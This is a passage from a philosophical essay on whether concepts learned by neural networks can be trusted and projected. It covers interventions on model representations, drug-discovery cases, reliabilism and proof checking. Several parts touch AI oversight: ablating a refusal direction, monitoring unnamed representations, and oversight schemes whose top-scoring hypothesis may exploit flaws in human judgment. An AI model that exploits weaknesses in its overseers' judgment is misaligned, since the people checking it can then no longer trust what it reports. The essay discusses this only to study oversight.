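A common objection is that manipulation supports belief in things but not in theories about them. Projection needs more than belief in things, because "electrons exist" tells us nothing about the next electron. But to change the charge on the ball in a controlled way, physicists had to assume a generalization, that every electron lowers the charge by the same amount. Hacking thought experimenters rely on many modest truths like this about what electrons do, and keep them when the grand theories change. A physicist of 1900 and one of today would disagree about what an electron is but agree about what happens to the ball. If manipulating a machine concept supported modest truths of this kind, people could project it without a theory of what it is.

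The other, more serious objection is that experimenters have to use concepts they already trust to say what they manipulated. In the early 1780s, the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated red lead in the gas we now call hydrogen and got metallic lead. He believed that metals contain a substance called phlogiston, which escapes when they burn, and that he had put phlogiston back. A modern chemist would say that the hydrogen had removed oxygen. Priestley did manipulate something, and his rule "add phlogiston and you get the metal" correctly predicted the result for the next batch. But his theory made it hard to explain why metals get heavier when they burn.

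A defender of Hacking can correctly reply that Priestley only thought he was manipulating phlogiston. But the success of his intervention did not show him that his description of it was wrong.

People who manipulate a machine concept must also choose how to describe what they changed. They could say that they raised the network's score for the concept, which is safe but only describes a reading on an instrument. Or they could say that they made the molecule greasier. That description uses well-entrenched words, but the network may be responding to something else.

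### Changing the model and changing the world

Researchers can intervene on a machine concept in two places, and success in one is easy to mistake for success in the other.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a concept by changing its representation inside the model. Pierucci and colleagues cite a case in which researchers found a direction in language models associated with refusing requests. Removing the direction made the models refuse much less often, and adding it made them refuse more. Schut and colleagues similarly amplified concept vectors in AlphaZero. Experiments like these show that the model uses the representation. Pierucci and colleagues also describe features from sparse autoencoders that matched recognizable properties of the input but had little effect on what the network computed, so being able to read a concept off a network doesn't show that the network uses it.

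But a model can use a concept that picks out nothing of importance. If researchers had found the direction for "taken at Mount Sinai" inside the pneumonia network and amplified it, the predicted risk of pneumonia would presumably have gone up, because the network relied on the hospital. KataGo likewise relies on its concept of a safe group to choose moves, which is why it loses its ring-shaped groups.

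Testing whether the concept matters outside the model requires changing the corresponding feature of the world, which for AlphaZero is a feature of the board. In the queen sacrifice described earlier, White is better when Black's pawn stands on h6 and losing when it stands on h7. Anyone can have a strong program analyze both positions, and since they are otherwise identical, the pawn must account for the difference. The link here is logical rather than causal, but the method is the same.

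Editing a network's input tests the network, even though it can look like an experiment on the world. If someone erases a tumor from a scan and the predicted risk falls, they have learned what the network responds to, but they have not changed the patient's tumor.

### Representations that nobody can name

Both kinds of intervention are easier to plan if people know what the concept means. Pierucci and colleagues consider cases where they don't. They call a distinction that a model represents and uses a *xeno-representation* if no adequate human concept exists for it. They separate *designation*, which is saying which representation we mean, from *interpretation*, which is saying what it represents. Coordinates or a procedure for finding the representation are enough to designate it, so researchers could locate, measure and change it before anyone knew what it meant.

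Nobody has yet shown that a xeno-representation exists. Pierucci and colleagues argue that they could exist because a network's internal states can be sorted in vastly more ways than people can feasibly describe. They accept that most of these ways are arbitrary and that only experiments can show whether trained models use any of the rest. They also suspect that researchers keep finding familiar concepts in networks partly because most methods start from a familiar concept and look for a match. Their examples are hypothetical. One is a representation that makes words far apart in a text more likely to share a letter, which is odd but easy to state once someone has found it. Another moves the model toward the same internal state when it processes apparently unrelated inputs, and nobody can say what those inputs have in common.

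They propose looking for structures that meet three conditions. The structure must turn up reliably across a defined range of contexts, changing it must affect what the model does, and attempts to put it into words must give weak or unstable answers while the structure itself stays the same. The middle condition is where the experiments come in. Let Z be the candidate representation and Y something the researchers can record, such as whether the model refuses. They look for

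P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

The "do" means that the researchers set the value of Z themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. In words, shifting the representation by δ changes the probability of Y. A complementary test replaces Z with a reference value. Researchers have to justify the value they choose, because setting a representation to zero doesn't always remove it.

Almost any large push will disrupt a network somehow, so Pierucci and colleagues ask for controls, including pushes of the same size in random directions. Suppose that pushing along the candidate direction changes the refusal rate more than pushing along any of 99 random directions does. If the candidate were no different from a random direction, this would happen one time in a hundred. But someone who tried 1,000 candidates like that would find about ten of these results by chance. Pierucci and colleagues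 therefore want researchers to search for candidates on one set of data and test them on another, with the procedure fixed in advance.

This is a sensible program, but I would put less weight on the third condition than on the others. We may find a good description next year for a representation we can't describe today, and no experiment could show that no human concept will ever fit it. Pierucci and colleagues also say that a representation with a clear causal role may turn out to have an ordinary meaning.

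The larger limit for projection is that Y is always something the model does. If the experiments succeed, people can generalize about the model, which is what Pierucci and colleagues want because they are concerned with the safety of AI systems. Monitoring an unnamed representation could warn people that a model was about to act in a certain way. But a biologist couldn't learn from this whether the representation tracks anything in a cell.

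### A pattern in twelve million molecules

Felix Wong and colleagues tested neural networks' predictions experimentally in a 2023 search for new antibiotics. They first measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections, and how much the compounds harmed human cells. They then trained networks on the results and used them to predict the effects of 12,076,365 other compounds.

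They then tried to explain the predictions by having a program search highly rated compounds for smaller pieces that the networks would also rate highly on their own. They called such a piece a *rationale*, and treated compounds that share one as a possible class of antibiotics. So far they had intervened only on the networks' inputs, because the program was cutting up descriptions of molecules.

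Wong and colleagues then tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that the ones that worked came disproportionately from the classes the rationales had picked out. One class worked against two kinds of bacteria that resist standard drugs, methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* and vancomycin-resistant enterococci, and reduced the number of bacteria in infected mice.

The review *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* contrasts this with the earlier discovery of halicin, an antibiotic that a network picked out without any explanation. Halicin is structurally unlike known antibiotics, with a similarity of about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures the proportion of small structural fragments two molecules share. The review treats the lack of an explanation as a weakness of the older method. But halicin's discoverers did find that it kills bacteria by disrupting the difference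 in acidity across the cell membrane. They just didn't know why the network had chosen it. A drug's mechanism can therefore be known even when the concept used to find it is not, and having a clear rationale for choosing a drug doesn't guarantee that anyone knows how it works.

The results support the rationale as a guide to which compounds are worth testing. They are weaker evidence that the shared piece causes the killing, since compounds in one class may also be alike in other ways. Chemists usually settle this by making pairs of molecules that differ only in that piece and testing both. If the piece made no difference, either molecule in a pair would be equally likely to be more active, and the probability that the molecules with the piece would be more active in at least 17 of 20 pairs would be about 1 in 800.

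This design would also work for a concept that nobody can put into words. Chemists could choose pairs of molecules that are as alike as possible on everything they know how to measure but have very different scores for the concept, then test both on bacteria. They would be using the network as someone might use a Geiger counter without understanding radioactivity. They would face the same difficulty as Priestley. If the high-scoring molecules also dissolve better, and nobody thought to match the pairs for solubility, the experiment would succeed and the chemists could mistake an effect of solubility for an effect of the concept.

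### A drug that needs help

*How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, October 2025) reports a result from C2S-Scale, a model that Google and Yale University built to analyze gene activity in single cells. Many tumors escape the immune system because their cells display too few protein fragments on their surface for immune cells to recognize. This display is called *antigen presentation*, and the signaling protein interferon increases it. The researchers wanted a drug that would strengthen the effect of a small amount of interferon but would not increase antigen presentation on its own.

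They simulated more than 4,000 drugs in two settings, one with data from patients' tumors where some interferon was present, and one with data from isolated cells. The model predicted that silmitasertib, which blocks an enzyme called CK2, would have a strong effect in the first setting and almost none in the second. The researchers knew of no earlier report that the drug increases antigen presentation. They tested it on human neuroendocrine cells, a type that was absent from the training data:

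| Treatment | Effect on antigen presentation |
|---|---|
| Silmitasertib alone | None |
| Low dose of interferon alone | Modest increase |
| Both | Marked increase, about 50% |

The experiment tested a prediction that the drug would have no effect as well as a prediction that it would, which makes it more demanding than a trial of whether the drug works. It also separated the hypothesis that silmitasertib increases antigen presentation regardless of interferon from the hypothesis that it does so only when interferon is present. Both predict the same result in tumors that contain interferon, but they differ when it is absent, and the researchers could create that condition in a dish.

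The size of the success is uncertain. The announcement comes from the developers, and the paper behind it, *Scaling Large Language Models for Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis* by Rizvi, Levine and colleagues, appeared as a preprint without peer review. It is also unclear from the announcement whether the 50 percent increase is measured against untreated cells or against cells that received only interferon. If the comparison is with untreated cells, some of the increase is due to the interferon.

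It also gives laboratory results for only one drug, and this success would be much weaker evidence if the team had tested other suggestions that failed. Biologists already knew of a relevant link for 10 to 30 percent of the drugs the model suggested. That is much more encouraging if such links are rare among the 4,000 drugs than if they are common.

Other models have done badly at similar tasks. In *CellVerse*, Zhang and colleagues tested a range of language models on cell biology and found that none did significantly better than guessing when predicting how cells respond to drugs. This doesn't contradict the silmitasertib result, since a model can be poor on average and right about one drug. But it is a reason not to trust the next suggestion just because this one worked.

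The laboratory experiment confirmed a prediction stated in familiar terms, such as drug, interferon and antigen presentation. Nobody located, changed or named whatever concept inside the model led to that prediction. As evidence for a machine concept, the experiment is therefore more like a good CASP score than like Wong's rationales, which at least identify a feature that chemists can add to a molecule or remove from it.

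### How far a success reaches

Buckner suggests that researchers could separate causes from mere predictors by using philosophical theories that explain causation through intervention, such as James Woodward's. On Woodward's account, a causal generalization must keep holding when people change the cause within some range, but it doesn't have to hold everywhere. For example, a spring may stretch one centimeter for every 100 grams of load until the load deforms the metal. Someone who has tried loads from 100 to 500 grams has good reason to expect a stretch of three centimeters at 300 grams, but little reason to expect 50 centimeters at five kilograms.

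The two drug cases cover a fairly narrow range. Wong and colleagues tested about one in 43,000 of the compounds they screened, and the antibiotic class worked against bacteria of one broad type. Many drugs that kill such bacteria can't get through the extra outer membrane of other bacteria, such as *E. coli*. Silmitasertib worked in laboratory-grown cells. Azizi and Perozzi call this result an early first step and say the real test will be in the clinic.

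Hacking's standard also requires more than a single success. Physicists became convinced that electrons were real because they could routinely use them to find out about something else. A machine concept would meet this standard if, for example, chemists regularly used its score to design molecules for probing bacterial membranes and the molecules did what the chemists expected. A long record of such use closely resembles entrenchment, but a concept that kept failing would stop being used as a tool, whereas in Goodman's theory failed projections add as much entrenchment as successful ones.

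A gerrymandered rival to a machine's concept can pass the same experiments. For example, the predicate "increases antigen presentation when interferon is present" has a rival that matches it in every dish someone has examined and reverses it in all the others. Silmitasertib passes the experiment on either predicate, and more experiments of the same kind don't help. To separate the two predicates, a researcher would have to vary whether anyone has examined the dish while still finding out what happened in it. Grue is slightly different, because anyone can turn a green stone into a bleen one by burying it unseen until 2041, but they won't learn anything from this before then.

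Intervention is much better at ruling out rival concepts when they differ over something people can control. Years of ordinary games did not expose the flaw in KataGo's concept of a safe group, but an opponent who suspected it only had to build a ring of stones to test it. The researchers who tested FourCastNet could not create a strong cyclone, so they could only choose which storms to leave out of its training data.

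Intervention does two things that prediction alone does not. It rules out explanations in which a third factor produces both the feature and the outcome, as long as the intervention doesn't also disturb that factor. It also lets researchers test a concept in cases where they suspect it will fail. But intervention is no better than the blind test at ruling out a rival concept defined by which cases people have already examined. The defense in both is to fix the concept first and then choose the cases at random.

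### Where nobody can intervene

Astronomers can't remove a planet to see whether its star gets brighter. Read strictly, Hacking's standard implies that people have no good reason to believe in anything in the sky that they can't use as a tool. Hacking partly accepted this and was skeptical about black holes. Most astronomers would see it as a reason to reject the standard as a requirement. Buckner also suspects that it is too strong to require that people be able to manipulate every real feature, and thinks some sciences may have to settle for showing that a pattern holds across many situations. Psychologists have long done something similar to check whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

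The search for planets around other stars is an example. When a planet the size of Earth crosses in front of a star the size of the Sun, the star's light dips by about 0.008 percent. In 2017, Christopher Shallue and Andrew Vanderburg used a neural network to sort such dips in data from the Kepler space telescope, and it found an eighth planet around the star Kepler-90. But two faint stars eclipsing each other behind the target, or a fault in the instrument, can cause a similar dip. The network might have learned a concept that lumps some of these together with planets.

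Astronomers can check whether a planet caused a dip in a star's light by using measurements prone to different errors. A planet blocks nearly the same share of light in every color, while one star passing in front of another of a different temperature usually does not. A heavy enough planet also makes its star wobble, which shows up in the star's spectrum even if the planet never crosses in front of it.

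Researchers can also intervene on the data. Scientists on the Kepler mission added artificial dips in brightness to real recordings and measured how many their software found. This test shows the range of planet sizes and orbits over which the method works. But it is still an experiment on the method, and the simulated planets resemble real ones only as far as the people who simulated them understood planets.

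Some experiments happen naturally. When a planet passes behind its star, a telescope briefly records the star alone. The drop in brightness is the planet's contribution, much as researchers measure what a representation contributes by removing it from a network. This is good evidence if the star doesn't change during those hours, which astronomers can check by watching many passes. But they can't create the cases they would most like to see. Kepler spent its main mission looking at a single patch of sky, mostly at stars somewhat like the Sun. To find out whether the network's concept of a planet failed on young stars that flicker, astronomers would have to point another telescope at some.

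## When is it reasonable to trust inductive reasoning that no human can follow?

Biologists who predict a protein's shape with AlphaFold2 don't normally determine the shape by experiment as well, because they used the program to avoid that work. They also can't follow how the program got from the sequence to the shape. If it is still reasonable for them to believe the prediction, the justification must come from outside the calculation.

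The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at some time if the person does not then know every element of it that bears on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque if human limits make it impossible to know them all. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) distinguishes having no access to the steps from having access but being unable to check them all. A program that only prints "hello world" isn't opaque to a person who understands the processor it runs on. AlphaZero's network is opaque to everyone, because even someone who could look up every weight in a copy of it could not check what they all contribute to a move.

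### Judging a process by its results

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed *process reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works. People were justified in believing what they saw long before anyone understood the eye. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), one major attraction of the view is that it explains justification through something more basic, the reliability of a process.

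A single success doesn't make a process reliable. Durán and Formanek quote an example in which a good espresso from a reliable machine makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, while a good one from a bad machine is only luck. Concepts discovered by AI can also be reliable, because a tendency to be right doesn't depend on how old a concept is or whether anyone can describe it.

Durán and Formanek adapt the view to computer simulations and call the result *computational reliabilism*. Researchers are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process. Goldman did not require anyone to know that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek want researchers to have reasons for thinking so. They name four sources of such reasons, which carry over to trained networks with varying success:

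- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that a program correctly computes a mathematical model, and validation compares its results with measurements. A trained network usually has no separate model of its subject to compute correctly, so most of the weight falls on validation.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. If they do, the result is less likely to come from a quirk of one model, though models with the same training data may share their quirks.
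- *A history of successes and failures.* This resembles Goodman's record of past projections, except that failures count against the method.
- *Expert knowledge.* Durán and Formanek consider this weak on its own, since an expert's opinion can be idiosyncratic.

The sources need to be reliable too. A simulation that starts from random positions can't be trusted if its random number generator is faulty, even if researchers carefully checked everything else. Durán and Formanek ask for reasons at each stage and admit they can't say where the chain of reasons ends.

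In a later chapter, *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, Buijsman and Durán (2024) point out that the account does not tell researchers how to combine the sources or over what range of cases a model is reliable. They give the example of a network trained to stand in for part of a climate model, which was highly accurate on its test data but could not handle sea-surface temperatures more than 4 degrees Celsius above those in its training data. The range matters as much as the accuracy here because climate scientists want to know about warming.

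### Rare errors that matter

Humphreys raised a different objection to reliabilism in 2020, arguing that a sufficiently serious error can show that a program never was a basis for knowledge, however rare such errors are. Suppose a face recognition program has identified hundreds of suspects correctly and then places an innocent person at a murder scene. A reliabilist would go on trusting it, because one error hardly changes its success rate.

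*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) accepts that this is a real challenge and sets out when trust should survive such an error. It begins with accidents, such as a one-time hardware glitch. If rerunning the program under similar conditions gives the same error, the error was probably not an accident. This check reveals little about a trained network's errors, because the network normally gives the same answer to the same input whether its mistake is deep or trivial.

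Most of his defense concerns systematic errors, which he attributes to faults in the grounds people had for trusting the program:

| Fault | Durán's example | His remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The grounds hold only in some conditions | Face recognition after people start wearing masks | Suspend trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the program |
| The grounds are wrong | A network said to pick out criminals by their faces with about 95 percent accuracy, using no theory of crime | Adopt better grounds when they become available, even if they undermine the program |
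| Something is missing | A patient flagged for misusing drugs because her pets' prescriptions were in her name | Have the relevant community debate and cross-check critical results |

Durán's rules are sensible, but they only help people who have already noticed a problem. Anyone can see a mask, but before 2022 nobody could have written "reliable unless there is a large ring of stones" into the conditions for trusting KataGo. Durán concedes that his rules probably won't cover every case, and he doubts that any theory could promise as much certainty as Humphreys seems to expect. He is right that a single bad error is a poor reason to discard a program if people can find out what caused it.

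### The generality problem

The trouble with ranges and conditions comes from a difficulty inside reliabilism itself. A particular evaluation of a Go position happens once, so it has no success rate. Only a type of process can have one, and every particular process belongs to many types:

| Description of the same event | How often events of this type give the right answer |
|---|---|
| KataGo evaluates a position | Nearly always |
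| KataGo evaluates a position with a large ring-shaped group | Unreliably |
| A computer evaluates something | Anybody's guess |
| KataGo correctly evaluates a position | Always |

Whether someone is justified in believing the evaluation depends on which description of the process counts. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) argues that without a rule for choosing the description, reliabilism has no implications about particular beliefs. It compares reliabilism without such a rule to the claim that horses win races because they are "the suitable type" of horse, which explains nothing if people decide which type is suitable by looking at who won. The rule must be principled, give plausible verdicts, and not rely on some other standard of good evidence.

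Conee and Feldman point out that a person's recognition of a face is an electrochemical process, an organic process, a visual process and a case of facial recognition. These are all respectable scientific kinds, but their reliability varies, so a rule based on natural kinds, though it seems promising, may not settle which kind to use when judging reliability.

The philosopher James Beebe proposed a statistical rule instead. It groups processes that solve the same problem by the same method, then divides the group by any factor that affects how often they succeed, stopping at the broadest type that no such factor divides. The rule looks ideal for KataGo because it would separate positions with large rings from the rest.

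Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, prove that the rule makes every true belief justified, including a lucky guess. Any type that includes both right and wrong answers can be split into its right answers, with a success rate of 100 percent, and its wrong answers, with a rate of 0 percent. The rule therefore requires dividing types until each is always right or always wrong, though a type with infinitely many cases may contain exceptions too rare to affect the rate.

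Even if we forbid divisions that mention the outcome, it is easy to get nearly the same effect with other divisions. *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (Buijsman 2023) discusses a person who multiplies numbers by adding them. This is a terrible method, but it is perfectly reliable for the type "problems in which both numbers are 2".

### Goodman's problem again

Choosing a type of process to rely on is much like choosing a predicate to generalize with. Suppose experts have checked 10,000 of KataGo's evaluations, all of positions without a large ring, and found 9,900 correct. The next position has a large ring. Say that an evaluation is *checked-or-ringed* if experts had checked it by today or if its position contains a large ring. All 10,000 checked evaluations are of this type, and so is the next one. If a 99 percent record for a type were enough to justify trust,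 this record would justify trusting KataGo's evaluation of the next position.

The type defined by "checked-or-ringed" is absurd, because success on positions that fit one half of the definition is no evidence of success on those that fit the other half. But rejecting the type for this reason means judging that its examined cases don't support a conclusion about its unexamined ones, which is the same as judging that "checked-or-ringed" is not projectible. Reliabilism can't replace an account of projectibility, because people need one to decide which successes count toward trusting the next answer.

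Familiar words don't solve this either. "KataGo evaluates a position" is an ordinary description, but everyone who relied on it to infer that KataGo's success would extend to ring-shaped groups of stones was wrong.

A reliabilist may answer that other theories have the same difficulty. Kampa notes in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem* that philosophers have suggested it affects every major theory of justification. For example, someone who says that beliefs need good evidence must also say what kind of evidence a particular observation is. This is a fair defense of reliabilism against its rivals, but it doesn't help a Go player decide whether to trust KataGo.

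Buijsman makes a more useful proposal, which is to measure a system's reliability only over inputs similar to the actual one, and only for the content of the belief in question. An image recognition system may be right more than 90 percent of the time on its test pictures and wrong about most possible inputs, which include endless pictures of static. In one experiment he cites, a network recognized vehicles perfectly in ordinary poses but misclassified 97 percent of the poses in which they could appear, including an overturned fire truck that it called a bobsled. Buijsman still thinks people can be justified in believing such a system about ordinary pictures.

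For rings, this gives the right answer if we compare rings with rings. But, as in Quine's account, judging similarity requires a standard. Two positions that look alike to a player may be far apart in KataGo's internal space, and KataGo presumably went wrong by treating large rings too much like ordinary groups.

The best reply combines Buijsman's idea with a rule about timing. Before they see any results, users can define the type by how its cases arise, and then test the system on a random sample of those cases. A Go club could define the type as "positions from our members' games this year" and have experts check a random sample of 300 of KataGo's evaluations. If all were correct, the sampling guarantee would limit the error rate to about 1 percent, whether or not the type is natural. The guarantee doesn't cover "checked-or-ringed", because checking only positions without rings leaves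 its unchecked half unsampled. The club could also list features that members can see before they know the right answer, such as the size of the largest group, and take a separate sample for each.

Dutant and Olsson would object that this measures the wrong thing. They imagine a man who calls any tree with fairly big leaves a maple. Near a wood full of maples he is usually right, but his belief isn't justified, because his method is bad. This is a good objection to a theory of justification, but it matters less to someone who only has to decide whether to bet on his answer, since his answers near that wood are usually right.

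The reply lapses when an opponent starts building rings on purpose, and people can sample separately only for features they have thought of.

### A clairvoyant and an expert

Laurence BonJour, an American philosopher, raised another objection to reliabilism in 1980. He imagined a man named Norman who is a completely reliable clairvoyant in ordinary conditions, but who has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour holds that this belief is not justified, even though a reliable process produced it, because from Norman's point of view its truth is an accident. Philosophers who agree that a person must have access to the reasons for a belief for it to be justified are called *internalists*.

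Goldman replied that Norman should have asked himself whether he was clairvoyant, and would have found no sign of it. This seems right about Norman, but it concedes something to BonJour, since it makes the belief's justification depend partly on what Norman could find out by thinking.

A biologist who uses AlphaFold2 can't follow its reasoning but has a reason to trust its predictions, because its CASP results are public and it has done well on similar proteins. The biologist is therefore in a better position than Norman, BonJour's clairvoyant, who has no evidence that his power is reliable. Someone who extracts one concept from a network and uses it alone is closer to Norman, because the track record is for the whole system.

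People constantly rely on reasoning they can't follow when they consult doctors, engineers and lawyers. In a 2001 paper, Goldman described the evidence a layperson can use to choose between two experts who disagree. The layperson can listen to their arguments, see how many other experts agree with each, consult people who assess experts, look for interests that might bias either one, and compare their track records. A machine may have by far the best track record. Its developers have interests too, but other people can publish independent tests.

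Arguments are harder to get from AI systems. A doctor can explain a diagnosis, and a second doctor can often find the weak point in the explanation. AlphaZero can't answer questions. Language models can, but their answers may not describe how they work, and Gemma's definitions of the new words it had learned were sometimes very inaccurate.

Human experts can't always explain their reasoning either. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) reports that in the 1970s, researchers tried to build programs from the rules experts followed, but many experts couldn't say what those rules were. The paper distinguishes *knowledge how*, which people test by watching someone perform, from *knowledge with a rationale*, which comes with a theory. It argues that deep networks generally produce only knowledge how.

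Theory helps people find the limits of a generalization. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* gives an example from Leibniz. Every people known to the Greeks and Romans had observed that day turns to night and back within twenty-four hours, and no amount of further data from the same lands would have shown an exception. But the rule fails on Nova Zembla, an Arctic archipelago where the sun stays up for weeks. An astronomer who knows that the tilted earth rotates as it circles the sun can work out where the rule fails without going there.

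Even an expert without a theory works in a field where rivals gain by exposing mistakes and colleagues are held responsible for their claims. Go programs now have such critics, but it took a dedicated effort to discover that the programs misjudge ring-shaped groups of stones.

How much to defer also depends on the kind of case. Suppose a program answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95 percent of the time, a specialist does so 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The program alone is right in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19 percent of cases, and the specialist alone in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4 percent. The program is therefore right in 83 percent of their disagreements, and a specialist who often overrules it will do worse than one who never does. But if the program is right only 60 percent of the time on some kind of case, and the specialist still 80 percent, the specialist is right in 73 percent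 of disagreements. The specialist should overrule the program almost only in such cases, which requires being able to recognize them.

People seem to be bad at judging when to trust such reasoning. Buijsman cites a study of a program that predicted house prices better than people did for the types of house it had learned from, and worse for other types. Users who didn't know how such programs work relied on it more for the unfamiliar types.

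Some philosophers have argued that people ought to defer to a highly accurate system as they would to an authority. Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine rejected this in 2024, arguing that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. They hold that a person who has properly learned to work with a system can nevertheless form a joint expert with it. Their account fits the specialist who knows when to overrule the program. But deference may not require expertise in their sense, since people rely on thermometers, which have no understanding.

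### Suggestions that someone else can check

People can avoid much of the problem by treating a system's output as a suggestion. The philosopher Eamon Duede argued in 2023 that critics of opaque models often overlook how scientists use them. If a network points researchers toward an idea that they then justify by ordinary means, its opacity does no harm. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart treats this use as uncontroversial but thinks that justification demands more. In his view, a network helps people understand why something happens only if it contains an explanation, and scientists typically don't know whether it does.

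In 2021, mathematicians working with DeepMind trained a network to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from measurements of the knot's geometry. The predictions were much better than chance, which suggested an undiscovered connection between the two. The mathematicians identified the three measurements that affected the predictions most and combined them into a new quantity, the *natural slope*. Their first conjecture about it had counterexamples, but they proved a corrected version, so nobody who reads the proof needs to trust the network.

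Wong and colleagues did something similar when they tested a network's suggested antibiotics on bacteria. The approach works wherever checking an answer is much easier than finding it. It works badly for a forecast of the climate in 2080, or for a chess move in a position too complicated for anyone to analyze. Researchers who test only what a network suggests may also miss discoveries it doesn't suggest, though this doesn't lead them into false beliefs.

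### Letting people judge the hypothesis

When nobody can check the answers, people might still be able to judge the generalization behind them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to do this in a 2020 post, *Learning the prior*, and his colleague Beth Barnes developed it in 2021 under the name *imitative generalization*.

The proposal is easiest to see with a case that Durán also discusses, a network that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies but relied on the snow in the background. Suppose there are 100 labeled photographs, nearly all the wolves stand on snow, and people want labels for new photographs taken in summer. Left to itself, a network may project the snow. Under imitative generalization, the work goes as follows:

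1. A machine searches for a hypothesis z, written in a form people can read.
2. People judge how plausible z is before looking at the data, and how probable each known label y would be for its photograph x if z were true. Networks learn to imitate these judgments, so the machine can score a great many hypotheses.
3. The machine picks the z with the highest total:

log P(z) + log P(y₁ given x₁ and z) + log P(y₂ given x₂ and z) + …

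4. People use this z to label some of the new photographs, and a network learns to imitate them on the rest.

Suppose the hypothesis "wolves are the ones on snow" gives each correct label a probability of 99 percent, and "wolves have longer legs and narrower heads" gives each 95 percent. After 100 photographs, the data favor the snow hypothesis by about 62 to 1. But if people considered the anatomy hypothesis a thousand times as plausible beforehand, it ends up favored by about 16 to 1.

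The total in step 3 resembles the two-part rule for description length, with human judgments of plausibility in place of the number of bits. The network in step 4 never has to project beyond the kind of cases it learned from, because people can check it by labeling a few more randomly chosen summer photographs. People make the risky generalization from winter to summer themselves, using a hypothesis they might not have found on their own.

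The scheme would reject C*, AlphaZero's gerrymandered rival concept, because people find it absurd, but it doesn't explain why they are right. Human judgment takes the place of Goodman's entrenchment, so if people's sense of what is plausible is wrong about some domain, the scheme will be wrong too unless the data are strong enough to outweigh it.

The scheme has more trouble with C itself. If people can't put C into words, no readable z will contain it, and the scheme may select a worse rule that people can read. If z is allowed to be a neural network, it can contain C, but then people have no way to judge z's plausibility. Even a readable z could be too long. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 23 years to read a billion words.

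Christiano and Barnes hoped that AI systems would help people assess such a z, for example by debating its weak points in front of a human judge. But in their own 2020 work on debate, some arguments were so long and tangled that the honest side knew something was wrong and couldn't show where. In a 2021 report with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, Christiano considered having AI systems teach people enough science to follow what a more capable system knows. They objected that adjusting a network's weights directly may be a more efficient way to learn than any science people could follow. If so, developers who insist on readable hypotheses will get weaker predictions, which will tempt some to drop the requirement.

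Searching for hypotheses that people find plausible is also risky. Among millions of candidates, the highest scorer may be one that scores well because of a weakness in human judgment. Picking the best of many entrants in a contest raises the same problem, except that here the scores measure what people believe.

### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, people can accept a result without following or trusting the reasoning that led to it. A *proof assistant* such as Lean is a program in which people or machines write proofs in a formal language. A small part of the program, the *kernel*, uses fixed rules to check that each step follows from the ones before it. The kernel applies the same checks whether the proof came from a mathematician, a neural network or a random process.

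In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released, with an announcement called *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of them came with Lean proofs, which readers can verify by running the checker, regardless of how the model found them. OpenAI said that the results without formal proofs could contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). For those, readers have to check the argument themselves, wait for experts to do so, or rely on the model's record.

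Users of the proof checker still have to trust its kernel, which is small enough for specialists to inspect, and others have reimplemented it independently. Users must also make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. In Lean's standard library, for instance, dividing any number by zero gives zero, and people who don't know this convention may misread a theorem that involves division. A model could therefore produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. Checking a statement is usually much easier than checking the proof, though it can still be hard when the statement relies on pages of new definitions.

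A proof removes the need for projection. If a model invents a property of numbers and proves that every number with the property is even, the result covers all such numbers, including those nobody has examined. A gerrymandered property that agrees with it on the examined cases doesn't undermine the result, because the proof doesn't rest on those cases.

A proof assistant can establish only claims that follow from definitions, so it cannot establish that all emeralds are green. Lean can verify mathematical facts about a network, such as that no sufficiently small change to a certain picture will alter its answer, but not that the answer correctly identifies the animal in the picture. In chess, the rules determine whether a position favors White, so a proof that every position falling under a concept C favors White would settle the question without relying on AlphaZero's record. But such a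 proof would have to connect the rules to the millions of weights that determine which positions fall under C, and no one knows how to write one.
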